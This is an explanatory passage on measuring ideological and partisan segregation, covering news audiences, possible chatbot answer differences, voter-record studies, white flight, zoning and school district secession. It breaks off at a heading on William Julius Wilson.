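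The rows also come from different kinds of evidence. For news, Gentzkow and Shapiro used what each outlet's audience reported about itself. For neighbors, colleagues, relatives and trusted people, they used a 2006 survey that asked respondents how many people in each group they were fairly sure were strongly conservative or strongly liberal. Respondents may know the politics of like-minded colleagues but not of the others, which would raise the figure. The main figures also leave out moderates. If moderates chose their news without regard to politics, including them would lower the index for online news to 0.047, while the index for political discussion partners would still be about 0.35.

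Online news scored low even though some sites had very one-sided audiences. The four largest sites, all fairly centrist, received more than half of the visits, and readers of partisan sites usually read other sites too. Visitors to the most conservative sites were typically more likely than the average online reader to have visited the New York Times site in the same month. Counting one-sided outlets therefore overstates how one-sided people's news is.

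Later studies follow individuals more closely. *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption* (Flaxman, Goel and Rao, 2016) examined the browsing histories of 50,000 Americans who regularly read news online and found that social networks and search engines were associated with greater ideological distance between individuals. *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation* (2025) matches voters to their Twitter accounts and gives each person one score for their neighbors and another for the accounts they follow. *Physical partisan proximity outweighs online ties in predicting US voting outcomes* uses Facebook data to compare the chance that people from two counties spend at least five minutes in the same place with the chance that they are friends online.

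### Two quantities for AI systems

The isolation index can also measure how unevenly political groups are spread across AI systems. If four chatbots had the same mix of users as the four neighborhoods, and each person used only one, the index would be 0.2. Since people can use several chatbots, it makes sense to count conversations instead of users, as Gentzkow and Shapiro counted daily visits to websites.

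This figure could be zero even if people got very different answers, because one chatbot can answer each user differently. Gentzkow and Shapiro faced a milder version of the problem, because two people may both read the Wall Street Journal, one for the news and the other for the editorials. They checked two days when most readers were presumably following the same event, the Virginia Tech shootings and the 2008 election, and found isolation no higher than usual. They also thought the cost of writing would prevent outlets from tailoring news to every taste, since no computer program at the time could turn a liberal account of an event into a conservative one, as chatbots now do on request.

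A second quantity is therefore how far answers to the same question differ between users, beyond ordinary run-to-run variation. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so even one user who asks the same question twice may get two different answers. That variation has to be subtracted:

Excess difference = average difference between answers to different users − average difference between repeated answers to the same user

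Suppose a chatbot is asked whether a city should build a tram line, and it says yes to Ann in 70 percent of runs and to Bob in 40 percent. One answer to Ann and one to Bob will differ 54 percent of the time. Two answers to Ann will differ 42 percent of the time and two answers to Bob 48 percent, an average of 45 percent. The difference between users therefore exceeds the average difference within users by 9 percentage points. If the chatbot said yes to each of them in half of all runs, single answers to Ann and Bob would still differ half the time, but the excess would be zero.

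A researcher could test whether politics accounts for an excess by comparing pairs of users from opposite parties with pairs from the same party. The kind of question also matters. Different advice on whether a tram is worth the money may suit people with different priorities, but if two people are given different figures for its cost, at least one of them has been misinformed.

Segregation and ideological isolation are hard to measure among chatbot users because their conversations are private. Anyone can read the same newspaper as its subscribers, but a chatbot's answer normally appears on only one person's screen. Software that records website visits can show that someone opened a chatbot, but not what it told them, and it can miss chatbots built into phones and other programs. Chatbot companies have the conversations but often don't know how their users vote. Surveys can ask about both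 politics and chatbot use, but few people could accurately recall the answers they received.

Measuring the excess difference is harder still, because real users seldom ask the same question in the same words, let alone several times. Auditors can repeat identical questions while posing as users with different politics, but an invented user lacks the months of remembered conversation that may shape the answers a real person gets. Volunteers can donate chat histories that include those conversations, but people willing to share them may not be typical.

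## Voter records and the political sorting of places

Voters are easier to track than chatbot users because most American states record each voter's party registration and address. Researchers can use these records to check whether Democrats and Republicans are increasingly living in different places, and how much of any change comes from people moving.

### The Big Sort and its critics

Some of Bishop's best-known evidence in *The Big Sort* (2008) concerned "landslide" counties, where one presidential candidate won at least 60 percent of the vote. According to Washington Monthly, 27 percent of Americans lived in such counties in 1976 and 48 percent in 2004.

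Abrams and Fiorina (2012) disagreed in *"The Big Sort" That Wasn't*, arguing that presidential votes depend on the candidates as well as on party loyalty. A county might give one Republican nominee 58 percent and the next 62 percent, and so become a landslide county without anyone moving or changing party. They preferred to use party registration, and Wilson Quarterly's *Hanging Together?* quotes their conclusion that geographic political segregation was lower than a generation earlier. They also doubted that neighbors' politics mattered much, citing a survey in which 84 percent of people never or rarely discussed political issues with others in their community (Wilson Quarterly, 2012).

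Registration records can lag behind voting, since people can vote for the other party for years before they change their registration. Findings also depend on the starting year. Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2014), in *Partisan Sorting in the United States, 1972-2012*, found that counties tended to become more competitive in the 1970s and 1980s, and that partisan sorting had emerged by 1996. They attributed the sorting mainly to the South's realignment and to voting in party strongholds, and only a small part of it to migration.

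The rise is clearer over a longer period. In *Partisan spatial sorting in the United States*, Kaplan, Spenkuch and Sullivan (2022) devised an index, similar to a variance, that measures how much places differ in partisanship. Using election results, they found that these differences rose sharply over five decades, even among precincts, the small areas in which officials count votes. The Week's *A nation moving apart*, apparently describing the same study, reports that voters are more clustered within states than at any time since the Civil War.

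### What 143 million voter records show

Brown and colleagues studied partisan segregation with the measure that Abrams and Fiorina had recommended. They followed more than 143 million registered voters in 29 states and the District of Columbia between 2008 and 2020, and checked files from two commercial vendors against each other. Segregation rose at every level they examined, from congressional districts down to census blocks.

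The main measure is the Democratic share, the number of Democrats divided by the total number of Democrats and Republicans. In 2008, a fifth of voters lived in counties where this share was below 40.3 percent or above 79.8 percent. By 2018, 25.7 percent did, an additional 6.1 million people. The proportion living in census tracts beyond similar limits grew from 20 percent in 2012 to 23.1 percent in 2020.

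Counties also became more divided internally. The dissimilarity index for tracts within the average county rose steadily between 2008 and 2018, from about 0.22 to 0.24, an increase of 9.6 percent. The average county was still far from complete separation.

Partisan segregation grew faster among younger voters. Among racial groups, it grew only for White voters and fell for Black and Hispanic voters. Election results, which cover every state, also show that counties' votes diverged between 2008 and 2020, despite a slight reversal after 2016.

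### Where the increase came from

A county's Democratic share can change without anyone moving, so Brown and colleagues divided the change among five sources. One was generational turnover, which they defined as people aged 25 or under registering for the first time while older voters die. The other four were moving, older adults joining or leaving the rolls, switches between the two parties, and switches between a party and independence.

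For each source, they calculated:

Contribution = (R × ΔD − D × ΔR) / (D + R)²

D and R are the numbers of Democrats and Republicans at the start, and ΔD and ΔR are the net changes that the source produces in each.

If 30 Democrats and 20 Republicans move to a county with 600 Democrats and 400 Republicans, the Democratic share doesn't change, because the newcomers have the same party mix as the county. If instead 40 young people in the county register as Democrats and 10 as Republicans, the Democratic share rises by about 1 percentage point. Ten Republicans becoming Democrats would raise it about as much, because each switch adds a Democrat and removes a Republican.

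The table shows each source's percentage of the total change. The county figures cover 2008 to 2018, and the tract figures 2012 to 2020.

| Source of change | Counties trending Democratic | Counties trending Republican | Tracts trending Democratic | Tracts trending Republican |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 12.0 | 14.1 | 22.6 | 23.3 |
| Generational turnover | 46.9 | 17.6 | 39.5 | 15.2 |
| Older adults joining or leaving the rolls | 41.5 | 19.6 | 31.3 | 33.7 |
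| Switches between the parties | −5.5 | 39.6 | 0.4 | 23.2 |
| Switches to or from independence | 5.2 | 9.0 | 6.2 | 4.6 |

Generational turnover was the main source of the shift in counties trending Democratic. Of the young people who registered with a major party, 73.6 percent chose the Democrats, compared with 61.7 percent of the major-party voters already on the rolls. Hispanic voters made up about 13 percent of the electorate in these counties but accounted for 40 percent of turnover's contribution, so part of the change reflects the ethnic makeup of the young voters. Switching between the parties slightly offset the trend.

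In counties trending Republican, party switching was the largest source of the change, and almost all of its contribution came from white voters. Some of these switchers may have been voting Republican for years. If so, registration records show the change later than it happened and overstate how much these places changed during the decade.

The figure for moving could be too high or too low. Brown and colleagues counted anyone who both moved and changed party as a mover, which makes moving look more important. But they added up all the places trending the same way, so a Democrat who moved from one Democratic-trending tract to another had no effect on the total. Moving matters more among tracts than among counties, partly because many people move to another tract in the same county. Moving accounted for 26 to 30 percent of the change among tracts from 2016 to 2020, a somewhat larger share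 than before.

Old moves can have delayed effects, which is a larger problem for anyone who argues that exit isn't to blame. Suppose a couple chose a Democratic suburb in 1995, and their daughter registered there as a Democrat in 2015. The decomposition would count her under generational turnover, although she lives there because of her parents' choice. It therefore shows that recent moves contributed little to recent change, but it doesn't measure how much all past moves contributed to existing segregation.

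*The Increase in Partisan Segregation in the United States* (Brown, Cantoni and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, traces some of that segregation back at least to the 19th century, when support for the center-left began to cluster in industrial cities.

### Why people seldom act on a preference for like-minded neighbors

Other things being equal, many people would prefer to live near supporters of their own party. In a 2013 survey for *Why Partisans Do Not Sort*, Mummolo and Nall had about 4,800 Democrats and Republicans choose between pairs of invented communities. Each community had a random combination of seven traits, including housing costs, crime and the local presidential vote. People were about 13 percentage points less likely to choose a place where 30 percent voted for their party than one where 70 percent did.

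But places rarely differ only in their politics. In a second experiment, people saw pairs of traits from a list of 62 and picked the one that mattered more in deciding where to live. They picked having neighbors who shared their politics only about 30 percent of the time. Crime and home prices ranked much higher with both parties.

Mummolo and Nall then looked at where respondents could afford to live. They counted a ZIP code as affordable if a home in the cheaper part of its market cost no more than three times the respondent's yearly income. For 38 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans, less than 5 percent of the country's housing was both affordable and in a ZIP code with more people of their own party. When the new ZIP code also had to have at least as many homeowners as the old one, most people in both parties had at most a tenth of the country's housing to choose from.

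The homeowner condition is a questionable proxy for neighborhood quality. Republican-trending counties have more homeowners than Democratic-trending ones, so the condition rules out many dense Democratic neighborhoods that a Democrat might consider good. The estimate based on price alone is safer.

The respondents' actual moves showed little sign of their preferences. Both Democrats and Republicans who had changed ZIP codes in the previous five years had, on average, moved to more Republican places. Strong Democrats had moved to places about four points more Republican. Mummolo and Nall suggest that members of both parties were drawn to suburbs and to the South, where housing is cheaper and Republicans are more numerous.

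### How movers can favor their own side and still mix

Far larger samples do show a preference in where people move. Martin and Webster's *Does Residential Sorting Explain Geographic Polarization* studied 1.4 million Florida voters who changed address between 2008 and 2010. Compared with independents who had left similar precincts, Republicans moved to precincts that were 2.6 percentage points more Republican, and Democrats moved to precincts about 2 points less Republican.

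Much of this sorting was a by-product of other preferences. Once Martin and Webster accounted for housing and population, Democrats' tendency to choose Democratic neighborhoods nearly vanished, and Republicans' tendency to choose Republican ones fell by about half. A Democrat who wants to walk to work may end up living among Democrats without meaning to. Republicans, however, seem to choose Republican neighborhoods partly because Republicans live there.

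Their simulation, in which moving made places more politically mixed, is consistent with these findings, though it can seem to contradict them. A small example with two towns shows why. The first town has 800 Democrats and 200 Republicans, and the second has the reverse. In each town, 100 residents with the same party mix as the town move house, so the movers are 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans in all. Whichever town they come from, 60 percent of the Democrats choose a home in the first town and 60 percent of the Republicans choose one in the second.

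The first town loses 80 Democrats and gains 60, so its Democratic population falls to 780. Movers favor their own side, but less strongly than the towns are already divided. If this continued, the first town would settle at 60 percent Democratic and the second at 60 percent Republican. Keeping both at 80 percent would require 80 percent of movers to choose their own side's town.

Florida's precincts behaved in much the same way. Martin and Webster simulated ten rounds of moves, with about 12 percent of voters moving in each round and nobody changing party. Even when they made the movers' partisan lean four times as strong as the real one, precincts kept becoming more mixed. Segregation began to rise appreciably only at six times the real strength, which fits their estimate that about five times would hold it steady.

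### Short moves within a metropolitan area

Gimpel, Newton and Reeves (2025) reached a more worrying conclusion in *Short-Haul Moves and the Political Geography of Partisanship*. They compared the 2012 and 2020 records of 32.3 million voters in 215 metropolitan areas across nine states. About 7.2 million of them had moved to another ZIP code in the same metropolitan area, and the other 25.1 million had not.

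They expected little sorting because people who move a short distance have few political alternatives. In the San Francisco area, only nine of nearly 200 ZIP codes had a Republican majority. A resident of the Noe Valley neighborhood would have had to move more than 30 miles to live in one. Around Philadelphia, there were Republican-majority places within ten miles of the city center.

Yet even in these moves, Democrats went to places 1.4 to 2.2 points more Democratic, and Republicans to places 1.6 to 2.7 points more Republican, with the largest differences in the smallest areas. The corresponding changes around people who stayed were about half a point or less. Gimpel and colleagues concluded that moving is the main driver of increasing geographic polarization, which seems to contradict Brown and colleagues.

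Much of the conflict arises because the numbers compare different things. Gimpel and colleagues describe their figures as the difference between a mover's old and new neighborhoods, but their calculation holds the old neighborhood's politics constant. The figures therefore compare Democrats and Republicans with movers from similar places who belonged to neither party. In the two-town example, Democrats moved from places that were 68 percent Democratic on average to places that were 56 percent Democratic, while Republicans moved to places that were 44 percent Democratic. The Democrats sorted relative to the Republicans, even though they moved to places less Democratic than the ones they had left.

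The same calculation also gives evidence of mixing. When two movers of the same party came from neighborhoods whose Democratic shares differed by 10 points, their new neighborhoods typically differed by only about 6. This agrees with Martin and Webster's simulation and with Mummolo and Nall's observation that people leaving very one-sided places tend to move to more moderate ones.

The data also can't support the claim about the primary driver, for two reasons. Gimpel and colleagues matched people who were on the rolls in both 2012 and 2020, which leaves out young people who first registered between those years and older people who died. Yet Brown and colleagues found that generational turnover was the largest source of change in Democratic-trending counties. Gimpel and colleagues also used each voter's party in 2020, after the move, so a Democrat who moved to a Republican suburb and then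 became a Republican would look like a Republican who had chosen to live there.

Their closer study of Philadelphia gives a better idea of how much short moves change places. Over eight years, newcomers from elsewhere in the metropolitan area amounted to about a fifth of voters in the median ZIP code. Such moves shifted the party balance by at least one point in a quarter of ZIP codes, and by as much as six points in a few. They shifted some state house districts by up to three points but no congressional district by as much as one. Many of the shifts came from Democrats leaving the city for more conservative suburbs, which made those suburbs more mixed.

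The findings of the four studies can therefore all be true, except for Gimpel and colleagues' claim about the primary driver. People mildly prefer neighbors who share their politics but give this preference a low priority. It shifts where they move by two or three points, which is too little to maintain the present segregation, let alone explain most of its growth.

### Whether places change people

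If places stay divided even though moving mixes people, something else must be pulling residents toward the local majority. Researchers can look for this influence by following people who move. Moving to another county doesn't change a person's upbringing, so if they switch parties afterward, the new place may be the reason. Brown and colleagues cite one such study, Cantoni and Pons (2022), as evidence that where adults live influences their party allegiance.

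Martin and Webster found the same pattern in which voters who moved to denser or more Democratic places became more likely to change their registration toward the Democrats, and the reverse for moves to less dense or more Republican places. The effects were small in absolute terms. For example, a typical increase in density raised former independents' tendency to register as Democrats instead of Republicans by about 0.4 percentage points, but fewer than 8 percent of the Florida movers changed registration at all.

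People may also move because their politics are already changing. Someone losing interest in the Republican Party might be drawn to a city and register as a Democrat on arrival. Paperwork makes the records harder still to interpret. About 31 percent of voters who moved between states changed their registration, probably because they had to fill in a new form and choose a party again, while people moving within Florida could just update their address.

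Even when Martin and Webster let simulated movers change party at the observed rates, precincts still became more politically mixed, but more slowly. They concluded that some people who never move must also be shifting toward the local majority's party. The party switchers in Brown and colleagues' study fit this description, but a national shift among white voters would produce switching in the same places without any influence from neighbors.

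There is less evidence from outside the United States. Mummolo and Nall cite a British study by Gallego and colleagues, covering 18 years, which found that Labour and Conservative partisans were more likely to move to, or remain in, constituencies that favored their party, but did not establish why.

### Somin's reply and the newer data

Somin answered the Big Sort objection in 2016, before most of these studies appeared. In *The "Big Sort" and other potentially harmful political effects*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy, he first argued that the data did not seem to show more ideological segregation than several decades earlier. Later studies found otherwise, at least for party supporters. Kaplan and colleagues found that partisan segregation rose sharply over five decades, and Brown and colleagues found that it rose between every pair of elections from 2008 to 2020.

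His second claim has held up better. He argued that movers do not divide neatly into red and blue, since many go to Texas from liberal states for cheaper housing. Mummolo and Nall found much the same, and Martin and Webster found that non-political considerations dominated. But movers do slightly favor places that share their politics, and Republicans do so even after accounting for housing.

Somin also calculated how little migration changes a state's politics. If newcomers make up 10 percent of the population and favor the Democrats 60 to 40, an evenly divided state becomes 51 percent Democratic, a two-point lead. This helps explain why moving contributes so little to Brown and colleagues' totals. Migration can change the politics of small places more, because newcomers can be a much larger share of the population, as the six-point shifts around Philadelphia show.

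Somin conceded that more foot voting might still cause more of a Big Sort. The newer data cannot rule that out, because they describe people whose choices are limited by housing costs and jobs, and Somin wants to remove some of those limits by relaxing zoning. With cheaper housing, more people could afford to act on the preference that Mummolo and Nall measured. Martin and Webster cite an earlier, similar case, Nall's finding that interstate highways measurably increased partisan segregation between cities and suburbs by opening up new suburbs to commuters.

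## White flight, new municipalities and school district secession

After the Second World War, new highways opened up the American suburbs, and most of the families who left the cities for them were white. Between 1940 and 1970, four million Black migrants left the South, and the Black share of the population in northern and western cities rose from 4 to 16 percent. "White flight" is the idea that this migration was part of the reason white residents left, because they wanted to avoid living in racially mixed neighborhoods or cities.

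### How many white residents left

During the 1950s, northern and western cities lost about two white residents for each Black arrival, but the arrivals did not necessarily cause the departures. White families may have left because of new highways, which could have made city housing cheaper and drawn migrants in. High factory wages could also have attracted migrants while helping white families buy suburban houses.

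The economist Leah Boustan, in *Was Postwar Suburbanization “White Flight”?* (2010), got around this problem by starting from events in the South.

1. She predicted how many Black people would leave each southern county from conditions there, such as how much land grew cotton, since machines were replacing cotton workers.
2. She assigned each state's predicted migrants to northern cities in the proportions in which earlier migrants had settled between 1935 and 1940. Mississippi's had mostly gone to Chicago and St. Louis, the hubs of the one interstate railroad serving the river counties, while Alabama's had gone most often to Detroit.
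3. She used these predicted arrivals to isolate the part of each city's Black population growth that came from southern conditions, and measured how the white population responded to it.

A new cotton harvester in Mississippi is unlikely to have affected white Chicagoans except through the migrants it displaced. The method could still mislead if the cities linked to cotton counties would have suburbanized faster anyway.

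Boustan estimated that each Black arrival led to 2.7 white departures. Some white residents would have left even without prejudice, because newcomers push up housing prices. In her model, higher prices displace exactly one white resident per arrival, so the other 1.7 departures reflect a dislike of how the city was changing. She couldn't tell whether people disliked the newcomers' race or their poverty, or whether they were reacting to their own street or to citywide taxes and schools.

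The median city received 19,000 Black migrants, which by this estimate led 52,000 white residents to leave and shrank the city by 17 percent. A new highway through the center had about the same effect. Over the longer period to 2000, cities lost only about one resident per arrival, partly because immigrants moved in. In a later book chapter, *Black Migration, White Flight*, Boustan attributes white suburbanization mainly to rising incomes, highways and cheap credit, and treats white flight as a separate cause.

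### The search for tipping points

In Schelling's bounded-neighborhood model, white departures speed up abruptly once a neighborhood's minority share passes some threshold. Card, Mas and Rothstein, in *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation* (2008), looked for such a threshold in each of more than 100 metropolitan areas. They compared each census tract's minority share at the start of a decade with the change in its white population over that decade.

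The researchers had to estimate the threshold from the data. Their preferred method picked the minority share at which a tract's white population grew at the city's average rate, with faster growth below that share and slower growth above it. Searching many possible thresholds can produce an apparent break where none exists, so they used two-thirds of the tracts to find the threshold and the remaining third to measure the drop.

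The white population grew more slowly in tracts just past the threshold than in tracts just below it. The gap, measured as a share of the tract's initial population, was 12 percentage points in the 1970s, 14 in the 1980s and 7 in the 1990s. Most thresholds lay between 5 and 20 percent minority, and they were higher in cities where white residents held more tolerant racial attitudes. Minority arrivals hardly changed at the threshold, so the total population grew more slowly past it, and builders put up fewer new homes.

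Easterly (2009), in *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence*, objected that a break at one point is necessary for tipping but not sufficient, because the theory also predicts that heavily white neighborhoods will stay white while mixed ones lose their white residents. Using the same census data, he found more white flight from heavily white neighborhoods than from mixed ones. This may be partly arithmetic, because a neighborhood that is 99 percent white can hardly become whiter, and the minority population was growing nationally.

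A more damaging objection is that the drop is a difference between averages, which a few fast-growing tracts can skew, since a tract can gain several times its starting population but can lose no more than all its white residents. A 2024 draft of *Segregation, Spillovers, and the Locus of Racial Change* (Davis, Easton and Thies) re-examined Chicago in the 1970s, where Card and colleagues had found a drop of about 30 points at a minority share of 5.7 percent. Many tracts below that threshold had also lost white residents, but their average change was positive because white families were moving in large numbers to a few fast-growing suburbs.

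The 2024 draft concluded that the tipping effects disappeared with newer methods and without the fastest-growing tracts. Davis and colleagues' more cautious 2025 version finds that the suburban drops in the first two decades came from white entry, that city tracts far from minority areas showed no tipping in those decades, and that tracts near minority areas showed drops averaging about 5 percent. Those border tracts did change drastically, but crossing a threshold explains little of the change.

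Boustan similarly estimated that neighborhood tipping accounted for at most a fifth of the white departures in the 1940s that higher housing prices could not explain. "Flight" is therefore a slightly misleading word. Many of the white families who bought new houses far from racially changing streets had not been living on one.

Some people do leave because of a new neighbor, though. *Distinguishing Causes of Neighborhood Racial Change* (Bayer, Casey and colleagues, 2025) compared homeowners who got a new neighbor of a different race next door with homeowners who got one slightly farther along the same block. Both Black and white homeowners were more likely to move when the new neighbor was next door.

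### The laws behind the exits

White families leaving the cities had federal help that most Black families did not get. From 1934, the Federal Housing Administration insured home loans, which made it much easier to buy a house with a small down payment. Its 1930s manual for appraisers recommended deed restrictions against "inharmonious racial groups", and it favored new white suburbs over mixed city neighborhoods. The Supreme Court barred courts from enforcing racial deed restrictions in 1948, but Congress did not prohibit most housing discrimination until the Fair Housing Act of 1968. By then, the migration that Boustan studied was nearly over.

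Zoning could exclude people without mentioning race. The Supreme Court struck down explicitly racial zoning in 1917 but upheld ordinary zoning in 1926. A suburb that requires an acre of land per house keeps out everyone who can afford only a quarter of an acre, and in mid-century America that included most Black families.

The political scientist Jessica Trounstine argues in *Segregation by Design* (2018) that local governments helped produce segregation and did not merely reflect residents' choices about where to live. They used zoning and decisions about public services to protect white homeowners' property values and keep the best services for their neighborhoods. She found that cities that adopted zoning early later became more segregated than others. As suburbs grew, a larger share of segregation was between cities rather than between neighborhoods of the same city. Residents of the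 cities that zoned early may have wanted separation more to begin with, but that would also fit her argument, since zoning gave them a way to act on that preference.

Where no suburban government existed, residents could create one and keep out unwanted neighbors without moving. In 1970, a nonprofit group planned subsidized apartments, open to all races, in an unincorporated area near St. Louis. Residents incorporated the area as the city of Black Jack, which then banned further apartment buildings. A federal appeals court struck down the ban in 1974 under the Fair Housing Act.

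School district boundaries became especially important in the same year. A federal judge had found that Detroit's schools were illegally segregated. Since most of the city's students were Black, he concluded that no plan confined to Detroit could desegregate the schools, and he ordered one that included 53 suburban districts. In *Milliken v. Bradley* (1974), the Supreme Court rejected his order 5–4. It held that courts could not include suburban districts without evidence that those districts had contributed to the segregation, or that officials had drawn district lines to produce it. In dissent, Justice Thurgood Marshall warned that metropolitan areas would each divide into two cities, one white and one Black.

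Because of *Milliken*, a white family in Detroit that objected to desegregation could escape it by moving a few miles. In parts of the South, where one district often covered a whole county, the same family would have had to move much farther.

### How boundaries make tax bases unequal

When one district covers a whole county, its rich and poor neighborhoods pay into the same budget. If a district boundary separates them, each side pays for its own schools. In the 1967–68 school year, two San Antonio-area districts described in the Supreme Court's *San Antonio v. Rodriguez* (1973) had very different amounts of property to tax.

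| | Edgewood | Alamo Heights |
|---|---|---|
| Taxable property per student | $5,960 | more than $49,000 |
| Tax per $100 of property | $1.05 | $0.85 |
| Local money raised per student, beyond the required contribution to the state program | $26 | $333 |
| Total per student, with state and federal money | $356 | $594 |

Edgewood's residents taxed themselves more heavily and raised less than a tenth as much. State and federal money only narrowed the gap. The Court ruled, again by five to four, that the Constitution allowed such differences. Many states have since given poorer districts more aid.

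Unequal tax bases also give a town a reason to keep poorer families out. If schooling costs $10,000 per child and the property tax is 1 percent, a family with one child in a $200,000 house pays $2,000 and leaves the neighbors to cover $8,000. A town can avoid that cost by allowing only expensive houses, even if none of its residents objects to poorer people.

Race also influences the number of local jurisdictions. The United States had more than 100,000 school districts in 1940 and has fewer than 15,000 today, because merging small districts saves money. Alesina, Baqir and Hoxby, in *Political Jurisdictions in Heterogeneous Communities* (2004), found that racially diverse places kept more separate jurisdictions, as if residents would give up some of those savings to avoid sharing a government. Income diversity had a weaker effect, and ethnic and religious diversity had little. To check that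 racial diversity led to more jurisdictions and not the reverse, they looked at changes during the two world wars, when jobs drew Black workers to some counties much more than others.

School district boundaries seem to matter more to parents than to childless people. In *Inequality in Children's Contexts* (2016), the sociologist Ann Owens studied the 100 largest metropolitan areas between 1990 and 2010. Income segregation between neighborhoods rose only among families with children. Among childless households it changed little and was about half as high. Owens found that rising income inequality among families with children and school district boundaries both contributed to the difference. The contrast with childless households suggests that parents were not just choosing richer neighbors.

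### School district secession

Parents unhappy with their school district can move to another one or try to take their neighborhood out of it. In a school district secession, part of a district leaves to form a new one. According to EdBuild, a nonprofit that studied school funding, 30 states had laws allowing this. In its 2019 update of *Fractured*, EdBuild counted 128 attempts since 2000, of which 73 had succeeded.

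State laws differ most in who decides. In Alabama, a city with at least 5,000 people can form its own school system. In Tennessee, a city must have enough students and its residents must approve the plan in a vote, but residents elsewhere in the old district have no vote. Six suburbs of Memphis used this procedure to open their own districts in 2014, a year after the Memphis schools merged with the surrounding county's. Few states require anyone to consider how a secession would affect racial or economic segregation.

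*Racial Segregation in the Southern Schools, School Districts, and Counties Where Districts Have Seceded* (Taylor, Frankenberg and Siegel-Hawley, 2019) found that district boundaries accounted for a growing share of school segregation in the southern counties it studied. Some of that growth follows automatically from drawing a new boundary. Suppose a county district has 1,000 white and 1,000 Black students, and a suburb with 400 of the white students and 100 of the Black students secedes. The dissimilarity index between districts rises from 0 to 0.3, even though no child has changed schools.

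The change still matters, because *Milliken* makes segregation between districts much harder to remedy than segregation within one. The old district could have redrawn attendance zones or moved students between schools, but neither new district can do that across the boundary. Families may also start choosing homes based on the new boundary. The southern data cannot show how much of this movement the secessions caused, because the counties' populations were changing anyway.

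Courts have more power over secession where a desegregation order is still in force. In a 1972 case from Emporia, Virginia, the Supreme Court held that a city could not leave a county's school system if doing so would hinder desegregation. Courts applied that rule to stop Gardendale, a mostly white suburb of Birmingham, Alabama, from leaving the Jefferson County schools. In 2017, a federal judge found that race had motivated the secession, citing evidence that included organizers' social media posts, but allowed the city to take over two elementary schools. In 2018, the appeals court upheld the judge's findings and ruled that Gardendale could not take over those two schools either. If the county had no longer been under its desegregation order, opponents would have needed to make a different and probably harder case.

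Residents of St. George, a suburban area outside Baton Rouge, Louisiana, first sought their own school district in the early 2010s. After voters stopped the district, residents campaigned to form a city. In 2019, 54 percent of voters inside the proposed boundaries approved the city, and the state supreme court allowed it to go ahead in 2024.

A separate school system also needed an amendment to the state constitution. The Louisiana Legislature's text of the ballot question proposed giving the St. George system the same authority as a parish, Louisiana's equivalent of a county. According to WBRZ's *Voters reject amendment for St. George to create its own school district* (2026), the new system would have taken over 5,800 students and land for a school.

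Louisiana voters rejected the amendment on May 16, 2026. WBRZ reported that nearly complete unofficial returns showed 69 percent against it statewide and 70 percent in East Baton Rouge Parish. WWNO's *Louisiana voters reject Amendment 2, ending bid for St. George school district* (2026) describes a grassroots campaign against it, with signs in many designs across the parish.

The two St. George votes suggest that the result depends heavily on who may vote. People inside the boundary narrowly supported the city, but a much larger electorate, including families who would have remained in the old district, heavily rejected the school system. However, these were different questions seven years apart, and Louisianans may have been inclined to vote no regardless of the proposal. WBRZ's *Louisiana voters reject teacher pay raises, judicial retirement, other amendments* shows that several unrelated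 proposals failed on the same day as the school system.

The effort to open more schools has continued since the defeat. By September 2026, St. George was looking for operators of charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, according to WBRZ's *City of St. George looking to partner with charter operators for school* (2026). These schools could give some families an alternative without a new district boundary.

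### The case for small districts

Defenders of small districts say that parents can influence a nearby school board more easily than a distant one, and that residents pay taxes more willingly for schools they control. The majority in *Milliken* also treated local control as a valuable tradition. A parent who is one of 5,000 voters has a better chance of changing a policy than one of 200,000, so secession can give those who leave more influence. It may also weaken the influence of those who stay because, in Hirschman's account, the people most likely to press for improvements are often the first to leave.

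The economist Caroline Hoxby applied Tiebout's theory to schools in *Does Competition among Public Schools Benefit Students and Taxpayers?* (2000). She argued that if families can choose among many districts, a district that wastes money or teaches badly should lose residents and property value, which gives it a reason to improve.

Comparing areas with many districts to areas with few could mislead, because poor schools may cause districts to merge or split. Hoxby therefore used streams to predict how many districts an area would have. When Americans first drew district lines, streams made it hard for children to reach school, so areas with more streams ended up with more districts. Streams should have no other effect on test scores today. She found that areas with more choice among districts had higher scores and lower spending, and that their students were no more segregated by school,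 which challenges the critics. Families in a large district can still separate by choosing different attendance zones.

Jesse Rothstein, who also worked on the tipping study with Card and Mas, could not reproduce Hoxby's main result. In a 2007 comment, he reported errors in her data and code and showed that her estimate depended heavily on her own hand count of larger streams. When he replaced that count with measures that anyone could repeat, the effect of choice was close to zero.

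Hoxby replied that his objections were wrong. She said he had replaced accurate information about where students lived with less accurate information, which would make a real effect look smaller. She also said it made little difference whether she assigned a stream to the area where it began or to every area it crossed, since more than nine in ten flowed through only one area.

Hoxby's reply answers some of the criticisms, but her result remains a weak basis for policy because the large benefit it reports depends too much on how researchers count streams. Rothstein's estimates show that this evidence fails to establish a benefit from competition, not that competition is useless. Average scores could also rise while the gap between rich and poor districts widens.

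### How much was free exit

No study calculates what share of this segregation came from free exit and what share from exclusion, and the two are hard to separate because each made the other more effective. White families mostly chose to leave, often for reasons unrelated to race, but the racial separation that resulted depended on Black families being unable to follow. If lenders, sellers and suburban governments had treated both groups alike, many Black families would have bought houses in the same suburbs, and white families' moves would have produced much less segregation. Postwar racial segregation is therefore mainly evidence of what happens when only some people can leave.

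The period after 1968 is a better test, though an imperfect one, because discrimination persists and so do the zoning rules and school boundaries from the earlier period. Segregation fell after the Fair Housing Act, which suggests that exclusion had been maintaining some of it. But Davis and colleagues note that 15 of the 50 cities with the largest Black populations, including New York and Chicago, still have high levels of segregation between Black and white residents.

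The other places white residents could move to also became more important over time. *Beyond Racial Attitudes* (Blair, 2023) estimated tipping points for 38,000 census tracts between 1970 and 2010. Differences in tipping points between metropolitan areas were at first more closely related to racial attitudes than to residents' options for moving, but later they were more closely related to those options.

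Parents' choices explain less of the recent change in school segregation than a tipping model might suggest. From 2002 to 2018, the fraction of public schools segregated by a concentration of minority students roughly doubled, while the fraction segregated by a concentration of white students fell even faster. Caetano and Maheshri, in *Explaining Recent Trends in US School Segregation*, found that the largest cause was population change from Hispanic immigration rather than parents choosing schools by race.

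## What happens to people in places the better-off have left

Many white families left American city neighborhoods after the Second World War. As open discrimination in housing weakened, many Black families with steady jobs left too. The sociologist William Julius Wilson argued in *The Truly Disadvantaged* (1987) that their departure helped produce concentrated disadvantage in the neighborhoods they left.

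### Wilson's argument

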